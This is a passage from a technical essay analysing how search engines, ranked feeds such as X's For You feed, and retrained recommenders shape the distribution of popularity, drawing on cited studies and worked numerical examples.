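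Cho and Roy also downloaded the pages of 154 web sites twice, seven months apart, and compared the links to the 7.8 million pages present both times. The 20% of pages with the most links received over 70% of the new ones, while the bottom 60% received almost none. Ordinary preferential attachment would produce much the same pattern without a search engine. In percentage terms, the pages between the 60th and 80th percentiles gained links faster than the top 20%, the opposite of what an exponent above 1 predicts.

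Traffic data fit the entrenchment argument even less well. In *Topical interests and the mitigation of search engine bias*, Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) repeated the two measurements. In a sample of 7 million queries on AltaVista, an early search engine, clicks were proportional to rank to the power −1.6. Rank was proportional to the number of links to a page to the power −1.1. Together, these results imply that traffic should rise with the number of links to the power 1.8. Across 28,164 sites, however, the power was only about 0.8 over the range where a power law fitted at all. Highly linked sites got less traffic than they would have if people had found pages only by following links.

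Their explanation is that people search for different things. A page with few links may rank first for a narrow query, even though millions of pages outrank it overall. When they added the measured variation in the number of results per query to their model, it reproduced the traffic data over four orders of magnitude. This match supports the explanation, but the comparison with a web without search engines is theoretical. The traffic figures also came only from people who had installed a toolbar from Alexa, a web-ratings company. The researchers suggest another possible cause, which is that people may prefer to link to pages that search engines don't already rank highly.

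### Attention by position in a feed

The search exponent may not apply to feeds, where people scroll past posts and may respond to several instead of choosing one result and leaving. Even for search, it probably exaggerates the effect of position, because the top results are usually also the most relevant, and the AltaVista logs don't separate the effect of position from that of relevance.

Jeunen (2023), in *A Probabilistic Position Bias Model for Short-Video Recommendation Feeds*, avoided the problem of relevance by using a million sessions in which a platform had deliberately changed the ranks of posts. Users see a post only if they scroll to it, so the attention each position gets depends on how far people scroll. If users had the same chance of stopping after every post, attention would fall exponentially with rank. Jeunen proposed that scrolling depth follows the Yule–Simon distribution,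 which has a power-law tail and is named after Yule and Simon, whose models led to preferential attachment. With its parameter set to 1, the chance of reaching rank R is exactly 1/R.

The power-law curve was better than the exponential at predicting which posts users viewed, both within the first ten positions and over the first 100. It also beat a logarithmic curve over 100 positions, but the two were nearly tied within the first ten. The average viewing rate at each position predicted views better than any of these curves, so a power law approximates attention on this feed well, but not exactly.

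Other studies cover only the top of the feed. In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) studied a feed they built on the social network Bluesky. The feed shows posts about academic papers, newest first. Users were four times as likely to like a post that appeared first as one that never rose above fifth. If attention followed a power law, s would be about 0.86. Because the feed is chronological, the difference can't come from a ranker that puts better posts first. Greenwood and Garg point out that it could partly come from users who open the feed just after a friend has posted.

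The Reddit experiment in *The Ranking Effect* implies a much gentler decline, with s of roughly 0.2 to 0.3. But participants had two minutes to choose up to three of ten posts, and most of them probably looked at all ten. The experiment therefore captures little of the attention that lower posts lose when users stop scrolling. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices.

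If these values held far down a ranking that all users shared, γ would be about 2.2 for the Bluesky feed and between 4 and 6 for the Reddit experiment. Neither study can establish that they do, because many curves fit a ratio between two nearby positions. A decline faster than a power law would concentrate attention even more. If users had a constant chance of stopping at each position, the decline would be exponential, and the model of Fortunato and colleagues would give γ = 1.

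*How Is the Mobile Internet Different?* used changes in how a Twitter-like service ranked posts to measure the effect of a post's position, and found that the effect was stronger on phones than on personal computers. The move to phones could therefore have raised s and made popularity more concentrated, even if platforms had not changed how they ranked posts.

### When users see different rankings

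The formula for γ requires a single ranking of everything on the platform, but these studies measured attention by position in an individual user's feed. The two rankings are the same only if every user sees the same items in the same order.

Fortunato and colleagues relaxed this assumption by showing each newcomer a random selection of the existing items, which includes each item with probability h. An item ranked better than about 1/h overall will usually be at or near the top of any selection that contains it. The first 1/h items therefore get similar amounts of attention, and below them attention falls as R^(−s), as before. If h stays constant as the network grows, these top items become a negligible share of all items and γ does not change. But if each user sees a fixed number of items regardless of how many exist, h shrinks towards zero, the top items remain a fixed share of the total,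 and the power law ends in an exponential cutoff.

This can matter a lot for the most popular items. Suppose a platform has a million posts and s is 1.6. With a single ranking, the top post gets 44% of all attention. If each user's feed instead ranks a random 1,000 of them, the top post appears in one feed in 1,000 and gets 44% of the attention there, or 0.04% of the total. Real feeds should fall between these extremes, because platforms don't pick candidate posts at random, and a post with wide appeal will be a candidate for many users.

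The size of the selection can also vary, as it does between broad and narrow search queries. Fortunato and colleagues measured this variation in search results and used it to calculate a γ of 2.1 for links between web pages, which matches the observed value. The model gives 1.63 if everyone sees the full ranking. The match is impressive for a model whose inputs came from search logs, but Price's version of preferential attachment also gives 2.1 with ten links per page.

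In all these versions, users who see the same two items see them in the same order. Personalization can also reverse the order, since one user's best post may be another's worst. If tastes were unrelated, every post would have the same expected exposure, however steep the attention curve within each feed. Personalization can also make the biggest hits much smaller without changing the tail exponent γ. If users belonged to 100 equal groups, each with its own posts and ranking, the top post in each group would have a hundredth of the platform-wide share that the top post would have under a single ranking. But γ would stay the same, because the combined distribution would consist of 100 copies of the same power law.

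Unlike search engines, feeds also seldom show a user the same post twice. Suppose all users had the same ranking, and each continued where they had left off. The number of people who saw the post at rank R would be the number who had scrolled through at least R posts in total. If everyone watched exactly 100 videos a day, the top 100 would all have the same number of viewers. Exposure would follow a power law only if the amount people watch did too, and no post could have more viewers than the platform has users.

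Personalization and the lack of repeats both flatten the top of the ranking, which makes the tail of the popularity distribution steeper at its upper end. The tail of Kuaishou's seven-day counts steepens in the same way, so either rank-based exposure with a flattened top or a log-normal could explain them. Telling the two apart would require knowing the position of each video in each user's feed.

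## How an engagement-trained ranker responds to past popularity

The ranking models discussed so far order items by popularity, age or fixed fitness. An engagement-ranked feed orders them by a model's predictions of engagement, so its effect on popular posts depends on how those predictions change as a post collects engagement. The For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the best available example because X has published much of the code behind it.

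### One ranking pass on X

*X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the documentation xAI published with the code, describes how the system assembles a feed. One component collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, Phoenix retrieval, searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It represents the user and each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and picks the posts whose embeddings have the largest dot product with the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

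A transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, scores the remaining candidates. It uses the user's recent engagements to predict how likely that user is to like, reply to or repost each candidate, and also how likely the user is to mute the author or report the post. The other candidates have no effect on these predictions. The system then combines them into a weighted sum:

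score = Σ wᵢ · P(actionᵢ).

X published the weights in August 2026. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a Russian news report, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the post's link. "Not interested" has a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. Suppose the model predicts a 4% chance of a like, 0.5% of a repost, 0.4% of a reply, 0.05% of a copied link, 0.02% of "not interested" and 0.001% of a report. The score is

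0.020 + 0.005 + 0.020 + 0.010 − 0.009 − 0.002 = 0.044.

X keeps adjusting the weights. By December a like had a weight of 0.708, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on the releases by a user named Mick.

The system then adjusts the sum in several ways. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reading of the August code, explains that an author's first post in a feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. If the post in the example were a stranger's second post in the feed, its score would fall to 0.021. The system selects 50 posts from a few thousand candidates and shows 35 after final checks. The author penalty limits how much of one user's feed a creator can fill, but not how many users' feeds a single post can reach.

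X's developers explained in a note that the weights in the August release multiply the predicted probability that one viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. They were responding to some readers who had divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov adds that a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. At a ratio of exactly a thousand, the report term would cancel just under half of the like term.

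### Do engagement counts enter the model?

The weighted sum contains no like counts, but the transformer could still receive them as inputs. Twitter's 2023 ranker also multiplied predicted probabilities by weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* It differed mainly in how it made the predictions. helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are inputs that engineers choose and calculate. These probably included running counts of a post's likes and replies. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes the 2023 release as heavily redacted, so the published code is not a complete guide.

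At least one part of the older system did depend on engagement counts. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, by ernests, reports that a post needed 16 engagements before it received one of the embeddings Twitter used for recommendations.

xAI writes that the 2026 system has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". Two documentation pages for the code, *recsys model* and *hash based embeddings*, support this. The inputs they describe are numerical codes for users, posts and authors, along with past actions and the part of the app involved. Bessi (2026), in *xAI*, a review of the May version, likewise found that the ranker works only from engagement histories and coded identities.

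codepointer, in *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, disagrees, writing that the model receives different inputs when a post has 100 likes at one hour old and 500 at three hours. The May release does include code that attaches engagement counts to candidate posts, which may explain the claim. But other parts of the system can use those counts, and the described inputs to the ranker don't include them. On balance, live counts probably do not enter the 2026 model directly.

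Like counts do matter elsewhere in the system. Mick reports that a post's 1st and 32nd likes each give strangers another way to find it, and that early likes influence which new posts from smaller accounts get a trial. These rules favor a post with 40 likes over one with none, but not a post with 40,000 likes over one with 40.

Code also can't show everything that affects the ranking. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) examined X's 2025 repository and found that the ranking models ran as external services, so the release did not show what the recommender does. The August 2026 release added the code that trains and runs the ranker, but what a model learns also depends on its training data. The ranker could learn to favour popular posts without receiving a count of their popularity.

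### Counts and rates

Under preferential attachment, a post's exposure depends on its count of past engagements. A ranker instead estimates engagement per showing. Suppose a post has k likes from n showings, and the model assigns it a single probability p that a viewer will like it. The usual training method picks the p that minimizes

−k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p),

which gives p = k/n. A post with twice as many likes from twice as many showings gets the same score, because dividing by n removes the effect of exposure.

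If X's model trains on individual showings of posts, it learns which posts get many likes relative to their exposure, and those may not be the posts with the most likes. Public discussion often blurs this difference. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), for example, a researcher says the model learned in training that posts with many likes, replies or reposts may interest others.

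The ratio k/n is unreliable when n is small, so a good estimate starts from what is typical and moves towards the post's own record as data accumulate. Suppose the typical post gets likes from 2% of showings, and this prior expectation counts for as much as 100 showings of real data. Then

score = (k + 2) / (n + 100).

A well-trained neural network should behave much like this formula, although it does not calculate it. It should rely on patterns from other posts until a post has enough data of its own.

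Three posts can have the same observed like rate of 5% and still get different scores. A post with 1 like in 20 showings scores 2.5%, one with 50 in 1,000 scores 4.7%, and one with 500 in 10,000 scores 5.0%. The second post's score is nearly double the first's, but the third's is only about a twentieth higher than the second's, despite ten times as many likes. Linear preferential attachment would give the third post ten times as much exposure as the second.

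A popular post can score below a new one. A post with 100 likes in 10,000 showings scores 1.0%, while a post that nobody has seen scores 2%. A feed that ranked by total likes would put the popular post first.

Luck still matters early on. A post that 5% of viewers would like has a 36% chance of getting no likes in its first 20 showings, which would lower its score to 1.7%. It has about an 8% chance of getting three or more, and three would raise its score to 4.2%. Further showings would correct either error, but a post with a low score may never get them. Such errors can persist when the ranker retrains on the results.

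### How popularity gets back in

Dividing a post's engagement by its exposure removes popularity from the score only if the system evaluates every post this way. The most direct exception is a model that receives live engagement counts. It can learn any relationship between past popularity and future engagement in its data, including one that exists only because earlier feeds favoured popular posts.

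Retrieval can also favour popular posts, and the ranker can only score the candidates it receives. Many retrieval systems select posts that similar users have engaged with. One such system in X's August code, SimClusters, sorts users into communities. According to ernests, the older version had about 145,000 communities and placed each user in 10 to 20 of them.

Suppose each like gives a post an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming a candidate for a particular user. With k likes, its chance of becoming a candidate is

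1 − 0.999^k.

The chance that a post becomes a candidate for a user who might want it is 1% with 10 likes, 9.5% with 100, 63% with 1,000 and nearly 100% with 10,000. At low counts, retrieval therefore acts much like linear preferential attachment, even if the ranker ignores like counts. The advantage of having more likes disappears once a post is a candidate for almost everyone who might want it.

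Real systems may behave differently, because similar users' likes overlap. In the simulation by Morini and colleagues, early counts hardly predicted later exposure under collaborative filtering, which suggests that retrieval by shared engagement does not always favour posts with higher counts.

Item embeddings can also store popularity. *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025) subtracts the average embedding of unpopular items from that of popular items, and finds that more popular items lie further along the resulting direction. The paper attributes this to training, which pulls an item's embedding towards the embedding of each user who engages with it. A popular item is pulled more often and by a more varied group of users, so its embedding moves further in the direction that users have in common.

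X's ranker also learns embeddings for posts and authors. By default, it maps each post's ID to two positions in a shared table of learned values. Different posts can share positions, so a new post may, by chance, start with values learned from unrelated posts. Posts soon become too old for the feed, but authors remain, so their past results can affect predictions for their new posts. This could produce a rich-get-richer effect among authors. The effect would be weak if the model learned authors' response rates correctly, because a large audience does not by itself mean a high response rate.

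Popularity has a much stronger effect when a model treats items a user has never seen as items the user rejected. Many recommenders train on a table with a 1 for each user-item pair that has interacted and a 0 for every other pair. If k of N users have interacted with an item, the best single probability for that item is k/N instead of k/n. Since N is the same for every item, the score is proportional to popularity.

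Suppose a platform has 10 million users. One post has 50,000 likes from a million showings, and another has 500 likes from 5,000. The second post has twice the response rate, so a model trained only on showings would score it twice as high. A model that counts unseen posts as rejected would score the first post 100 times as high. Retrieval models are especially prone to this error because they have to compare millions of posts that a given user has never seen.

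Finally, users can see like counts. If a high count makes people more willing to like a post, the post's actual response rate rises, and an accurate ranker will raise its score. The Reddit experiment described earlier showed no significant effect of this kind, at least for popular posts.

### Popularity in the score matrix

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, offer a mathematical account of how popularity can dominate recommendations. They studied models that score each pair of user and item with the dot product of two embeddings, sometimes followed by a further transformation. The scores form a matrix Ŷ with a row for each user and a column for each item. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this matrix into a sum of simple patterns:

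Ŷ = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

In each pattern, p contains one number per user, q contains one number per item, and the singular value σ measures the pattern's strength. The patterns are numbered from strongest to weakest, so if q₁ is proportional to item popularity, the strongest pattern ranks the same popular items highest for every user, and only the weaker patterns can reflect personal taste.

Lin and colleagues trained three models on each of three data sets, using three training objectives. In every case, the cosine similarity between q₁ and the list of item popularities was above 0.98, where 1 means identical directions. But cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest entries, so this result is only weak evidence of how the models treat unpopular items.

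The alignment between q₁ and popularity is not very surprising. If users differed only in how active they were, the expected number of interactions between a user and an item would be proportional to the user's activity times the item's popularity. The table would then have a single pattern, with q₁ exactly proportional to popularity. Differences in taste add further patterns, but the first can remain the strongest.

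The models amplify this pattern. In a data set from Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of all interactions. A standard model gave those items more than 99.7% of the places in its recommendations, and the top 0.6% alone got more than 63%.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why recommenders favor popular items. An embedding with few dimensions can represent only a few patterns, so the model keeps the strongest one and loses many of the patterns that describe individual tastes. The model also learns the strongest pattern first. In their experiments on film ratings, popular items dominated recommendations most at the start of training and less later, but the bias remained pronounced unless training went on for very long. Using fewer dimensions also led to more recommendations of popular items.

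They then added a penalty on σ₁ to the training objective and tested it on seven data sets, where it reduced popularity bias and improved the recommendations. This is stronger evidence than the alignment alone, because weakening the pattern changed the outcome.

Their theoretical explanation assumes that item popularity follows a power law. If the item at rank g has popularity proportional to g^(−α), and α is more than 2, they prove that

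cos(r, q₁) ≥ √[(2 − ζ(α)) / ζ(2α)],

where r is the list of item popularities and ζ(α) = 1 + 2^(−α) + 3^(−α) + …. But an α above 2 corresponds to a tail exponent γ below 1.5, and the top item alone would then have more than 60% of all interactions. The formula guarantees a cosine of 0.98 only when α is about 5 and the top item has about 96%. It therefore can't explain the alignment on ordinary platforms, where popularity is much less concentrated. A more general version of the bound also uses σ₁, but it still assumes a power law.

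Lyubinin removed that assumption. One of the new bounds depends on the total of the squared item popularities divided by the number of users, called μ. If μ is greater than σ₂², then

cos²(r, q₁) ≥ (σ₁² / μ) · (μ − σ₂²) / (σ₁² − σ₂²).

Suppose σ₁² is 100 and σ₂² is 20. The cosine must then be at least 0.97 if μ is 80 and at least 0.79 if μ is 40. If μ is 20 or less, the bound guarantees nothing. The bound therefore ensures that popularity dominates the first pattern only when that pattern is much stronger than the second and accounts for most of the differences in popularity. Lyubinin also proves upper limits on the alignment and notes that the alignment can weaken when popularity is log-normal or has a truncated tail.

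The shape of the popularity distribution could therefore affect how strongly a recommender favours popular items, as well as the reverse. The same model might amplify popular items more on a platform where item popularity was already close to a power law than on one where it was log-normal.

On X, this account fits retrieval more naturally than ranking. Phoenix retrieval also compares embeddings by dot product, and any practical embedding has far fewer dimensions than there are posts (the public demonstration model uses 256). The ranker is a transformer that combines a user's history with each candidate in more complicated ways, so results about dot products don't carry over to it directly. The Douban figures also describe recommendations from a fixed data set, not the popularity that develops when people use a feed.

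### From score to exposure

A small difference in score can greatly change a post's exposure, because attention falls steeply with rank. The size of the change depends on how many other posts have similar scores.

Suppose 100,000 posts compete in a single ranking. All of them score above 2%, and the number of posts above a given score falls tenfold with each additional percentage point, so 10,000 score above 3% and 1,000 above 4%. Attention is inversely proportional to rank (s = 1). The table applies the earlier smoothing formula to a post whose observed response rate stays at 5%.

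| Showings | Likes | Score | Approximate rank | Exposure relative to first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2.50% | 31,600 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 3.50% | 3,160 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 4.73% | 187 | 169 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 4.97% | 107 | 295 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 5.00% | 101 | 314 |

At first, exposure rises faster than the number of likes. Going from 5 likes to 50 multiplies exposure by 17, but going from 50 to 500 multiplies it by only 1.7, and the next tenfold increase adds 6%. As an attachment function, exposure is superlinear between about 1 and 23 likes and sublinear above that, with an exponent that approaches zero as likes increase.

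A steeper ranking strengthens the early effect. If s is 1.6, going from 5 likes to 50 multiplies exposure by about 92, but going from 500 to 5,000 adds only about 10%. If scores are more spread out, so that it takes two percentage points to pass nine-tenths of the competition, all these exponents are halved. With s at 1, exposure would then never rise faster than the number of likes. Personalized rankings should also weaken the effect.

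Early likes could explain why two equally appealing posts end up with very different popularity. If one post gets a few early likes and the other gets none, the first can receive many times the exposure before the ranker has enough data to estimate their appeal accurately. But this early advantage does not produce the power-law tail of preferential attachment, because a ranker that estimates engagement rates gives a post little further benefit from its popularity once it has been shown a few thousand times. Any power law in the tail would need another cause, such as a lasting ranking of posts by appeal.

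The other routes could change this result if they made the score depend on popularity. In the example, exposure would be proportional to past likes if every tenfold increase in likes added one percentage point to the score. A model could do this by using the logarithm of the like count as an input with a constant weight. Attachment would be sublinear with a smaller weight and superlinear with a larger one.

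If a post's score rose in direct proportion to its like count, as it can when a model treats unseen items as rejected, its exposure would grow exponentially with likes until the post reached the top. A few posts would then dominate the feed, much as the top 0.6% of items dominated recommendations on Douban. Linear preferential attachment lies between this outcome and the levelling-off in the table. A ranker would produce it only if its scores rose with the logarithm of popularity at one specific rate.

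## What happens when the ranker is retrained on its own results

In the feedback loop, a feed shows some items, the platform records how users respond, and engineers retrain the ranker on those records before it selects the next items. If a few lucky early likes led the ranker to overrate a post, retraining could correct, preserve or increase that error.

### A fixed set of items

The simplest model of the loop has a fixed set of items and no separate ranker. Each new view goes to an item with probability proportional to k^β, where k is the item's current view count and β is the attachment exponent (earlier called α). Mathematicians call this a generalized Pólya urn. In the original Pólya urn, someone repeatedly draws a coloured ball and puts it back with another of the same colour. In this model, each colour is an item and each ball is a view.

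*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes how the shares of views develop in the long run, including when items differ in a fixed fitness η that multiplies k^β.

| Feedback | Items with equal fitness | Items with different fitness |
|---|---|---|
| β < 1 | Shares become equal | Shares settle in proportion to η^(1/(1−β)) |
| β = 1 | Shares settle at lasting values that depend on early luck | The fittest item's share slowly approaches 100% |
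| β > 1 | One item gets all but a finite number of views | One item does so, but not always the fittest |

When β is below 1, the effects of luck can take a very long time to fade. At β = 0.9, a thousandfold increase in total views only halves the differences in share between equally appealing items. If β is also above ½, one item eventually takes a permanent lead, even as the shares become more equal.

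At β = 1, early luck has a lasting but limited effect. If equally appealing items start with one view each, their view counts end up with the same thin-tailed distribution as those of same-age items under linear preferential attachment. The distribution doesn't become a power law because a fixed catalogue has no new arrivals.

Small differences in fitness matter more at β = 1, though they take time to show. Ignoring chance, if two posts start with one view each and one has 90% of the other's fitness, the weaker post will have roughly 250,000 views when the stronger one has a million. The ratio between them keeps growing.

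When β is above 1, a small early lead is often decisive. If two equally appealing posts have 110 and 90 views and β is 1.5, the leader has about a 98% chance of eventually taking over. Even a post twice as appealing as its rival will probably lose at this β if both already have many views and the rival has more than four times as many. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (Gottfried and Großkinsky, 2024) shows that a losing item's final count has a power-law tail. That tail describes how one item's count varies over repeated runs, not how counts vary between the items in one feed.

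Feedback weaker than linear can still produce great inequality if items differ in fitness. An item with twice the fitness of another ends up with 4 times its views at β = 0.5, 32 times at β = 0.8 and 1,024 times at β = 0.9. On a logarithmic scale, the loop multiplies every difference in fitness by 1/(1 − β). If fitness is log-normal with σ = 0.6, popularity at β = 0.8 is still log-normal but with σ = 3, about the width that Kuaishou's published figures imply. If fitness has a power-law tail, popularity also has one, with a lower γ.

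The same is true if the ranker retrains at intervals instead of after every view. Suppose it learns only from the latest period and divides the next period's views in proportion to k^β, where k is an item's views in the latest period. Among equally appealing items, each retraining multiplies ln k by β and adds the same constant for every item. A log-normal distribution therefore stays log-normal, with its σ multiplied by β. Starting from σ = 2, five retrainings at β = 1.2 raise σ to about 5. The top 0.1% of items' share of views rises from 14% to 97%, but the distribution is still log-normal, not a power law.

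For a ranker that estimates engagement rates, β varies with an item's like count. In the earlier example, it was above 1 at low counts and close to 0 at high ones. Only the feedback at high counts determines whether one item takes over the urn, so this kind of ranker would not create a monopoly.

### Simulations with real recommenders

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* replaces the urn with working recommenders and simulated users. It starts with purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers across 1,448 items, and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm across 9,254 artists. The researchers set up eight recommenders with six months of data, then simulated two years of choices, retraining each recommender every month. Each simulated user made as many choices per day as the real user had. The researchers varied the share of choices made from a list of 20 recommendations between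 zero and 100%, and the rest followed the user's own preferences.

On Amazon, purchases generally became more concentrated as users relied more on recommendations. The clearest case was SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network of users and items. At the end of the two years, the Gini coefficient was 0.71 in runs where users ignored its recommendations and 0.95 in runs where they followed only its recommendations. Within each run, concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests that it was approaching a limit.

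Much of this effect may not depend on retraining. In a test before the simulation began, SpectralCF recommended 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25. The three recommenders with the steepest increases in concentration, SpectralCF, DCN-V2 and BPR, were also the three that recommended the fewest different items. They covered 1.7% to 7.5% of the catalogue, while the other five covered 39% to 71%. A recommender that suggests so few items would concentrate purchases even without retraining. The paper reports no run without retraining that could separate the two effects.

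On Last.fm the changes were small. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, and its extra plays came mainly from people who already listened to it. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to those a user has already chosen, even shifted some listening towards less popular artists.

The comparison with users who ignore recommendations also needs care, because the simulated users already favour popular items. If s is the number of times all users have chosen an item, a user's chance of choosing it unprompted is proportional to

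(1 + s)^(G/τ),

apart from random noise and a small bonus for rare items. G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past choices, and τ is the user's tendency to explore. When G equals τ, this is linear preferential attachment among the items the user considers, and 40% of those items come from a list of the most popular ones. The Gini of 0.71 therefore already includes a strong rich-get-richer effect. The simulation shows what recommenders add to that effect, not what they do in its absence.

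The paper reports Gini coefficients and plots popularity against rank, but does not test the shape of the tail. On Amazon, the top items gained purchases and the curve beyond them fell more steeply than before. This looks more like a dominant group separating from the rest than like a power law.

An earlier study by the same group, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), found both this outcome and its opposite. It simulated 2,191 Amazon customers choosing among 1,561 product categories. When users relied entirely on LightGCN, another recommender based on the network of users and items, all new purchases went to the 20 most popular categories. This is condensation, although the number of categories was probably 20 because the recommendation list had 20 entries. Under NeuMF, a neural network and the most accurate of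 the seven recommenders tested, purchases rose almost evenly across all categories and the curve of purchases against rank kept its shape, although the distribution of distinct buyers across categories became more concentrated.

The results seem to depend heavily on the set-up. In the 2025 study, SpectralCF made users' purchases only moderately more alike, but in the 2026 study it was among the recommenders with the strongest effect. Both studies used the same source of Amazon data, though they selected customers differently and retrained on different amounts of past data.

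### A change that is hard to reverse

In *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems*, Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015) simulated a similar loop using film ratings from MovieLens and Netflix. At each step, every simulated user replaced the oldest film in their history with a new one, so the amount of data stayed constant. The recommender suggested films that shared viewers with films in the user's history, and one setting controlled how strongly it favoured popular films.

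With the strongest preference for popular films, the Gini coefficient rose from 0.67 to 0.88 on MovieLens and from 0.82 to 0.95 on Netflix. With a preference for unpopular films, it fell to 0.31 on MovieLens and 0.28 on Netflix. The most accurate setting was between these extremes but still increased inequality. Keeping inequality at its original level would have put accuracy 17% below its best on MovieLens and 12% below its best on Netflix.

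Recommendation could concentrate choices even more than preferential attachment does. Under preferential attachment, any film has some chance of attracting the next viewer, but a list of 20 excludes every film that isn't on it. If different users' lists overlap, the same films keep getting chosen.

The concentration was also hard to reverse. When Zeng and colleagues started from an even distribution and switched to the popularity-favouring recommender, the system became as concentrated as before. But switching a concentrated system to the opposite setting only partly reduced its inequality. Films that had lost all their viewers no longer shared viewers with other films, so the recommender had no basis for suggesting them.

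*Ranking in evolving complex networks* (Liao, Mariani and colleagues, 2017), a review of ranking methods, describes the end state as one in which a handful of items hold everyone's attention. That exaggerates the concentration in these data. A film can appear only once in a user's history, and the 943 MovieLens users have 82,520 entries in their histories, so at least 88 films must keep some viewers. A Gini of 0.88 corresponds to about 200 of the 1,682 films sharing all the viewers equally.

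Zeng and colleagues also looked at real data from Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens, and found that the most popular items' share grew over time on all three. These sites used recommenders throughout, and the study had no comparison group without them, so the trend could have had other causes.

### When retraining corrects an early error

A ranker gets new data only about the items it shows, so it can correct an error about an item only if it keeps showing that item. Films without viewers are an extreme case of this problem.

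Suppose the feed scores posts with the earlier smoothing formula, (k + 2)/(n + 100) for k likes from n showings, and stops showing any post whose score falls below 1.5%. A new post disappears if its first 34 showings bring no likes. The feed drops about 19% of the posts that 5% of viewers would like, nearly all of them after 34 showings without a like. Retraining doesn't bring these posts back, because the ranker has no new data about them.

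Retraining corrects the opposite error, overrating a post. A post that only 1% of viewers would like might get 3 likes from its first 20 showings, which would raise its score to 4.2% and lead the feed to show it more often. If the next 1,000 showings brought 10 likes, the score would fall to 1.3% and the feed would drop the post. Retraining on selected data therefore removes overrated posts more reliably than it promotes underrated ones.

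This asymmetry can leave one of two equally appealing posts with 34 views while the other gets 200,000. But it does not create a power-law tail alone, because the popularity of the surviving posts still depends on how the feed divides exposure among them.

A different difficulty arises when predictions change how users behave, which theorists call performative prediction. Suppose a post's like rate is 2% plus half of whatever rate the ranker predicts, perhaps because a high prediction leads to more visible likes, which make later viewers more willing to like the post. If the ranker predicts 6%, the actual rate is 5%. After retraining, it predicts 5%, and the actual rate becomes 4.5%. With further retraining, the prediction approaches 4%, as it would if it had started at 1%.

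In general, if the actual rate equals a constant a plus b times the predicted rate, each retraining multiplies the remaining error by b. Early errors fade when b is between 0 and 1. When b is above 1, they grow until some other limit stops them. But even when the errors fade, the ranker doesn't recover the rate the post would have had without the ranker's influence. In the example, it ends up correctly predicting 4%, although half of that rate comes from the prediction. A ranker's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a post's popularity reflects its original appeal.

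*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) studies a loop in which recommendations change a user's interests. In its basic example, a user's interest in an item rises after a click and falls if the user sees the item without clicking. The paper calls the loop degenerate if interest drifts without limit, and proves that, under mild conditions, this happens with an item that the system never stops showing.

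They then simulated recommenders that repeatedly chose 5 items from a fixed set of 100. Every method except random selection soon narrowed its choices to about five items. A recommender that knew the user's current interests exactly caused faster drift than two standard methods that learned them from clicks. Small random errors in its knowledge sped up the drift further by helping it find items with more potential to hold the user's interest, but larger errors slowed the drift. When the set of items grew steadily, the two learning methods avoided the drift, but the recommender with exact knowledge did not.

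These results concern one user's interests, not item popularity across a platform. If each user's interests narrowed to a different set of items, total popularity could remain fairly even. The loop concentrates popularity only if it pushes many users towards the same items. In the Amazon simulation, LightGCN did this and NeuMF did not.

### Power law, condensation or a wider distribution

None of these models shows retraining turning a log-normal into a power law. When past popularity has a moderate influence, the loop tends to widen the distribution that differences in appeal would have produced anyway, without changing its shape. When popularity dominates the scores and recommendation lists are short, the result is closer to condensation, with most items getting almost nothing. Nothing in the training process makes it likely that exposure will rise in exact proportion to popularity, as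 a power law from preferential attachment would require.

The simulations probably overstate how much slow retraining affects individual posts. Products, films and artists remain available for years, so they can go through many monthly updates. Posts fade much faster, so the loop can affect an individual post only if the system updates its predictions within hours or days. Slower retraining could still favour established authors, but the inconsistent results of Kuaishou's creators suggest that this effect is weak there or something else outweighs it.

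Experimental evidence from live platforms is limited. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment at an online retailer by Dokyun Lee and Kartik Hosanagar, in which collaborative filtering made individual customers' purchases more varied but concentrated sales overall. This supports the simulations on the direction of the effect, but not on the shape of the tail. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed the tail of a live feed through successive retrainings. To isolate the effect of retraining, a platform could keep retraining the ranker for one group of users and freeze it for another, keeping each group's engagement data separate. Both groups would need the same supply of new posts, since a difference in supply could itself change the tail.

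## How ageing, exploration and staged release shape the tail

In the basic model of preferential attachment, items don't lose appeal as they age, new items get no special treatment, and an item's audience can grow without limit. Real feeds differ on all three points. Posts lose attention within hours or days, platforms often test new posts on a small audience or reserve some exposure for them, and no post can reach more people than the platform has.

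### Preferential attachment with ageing

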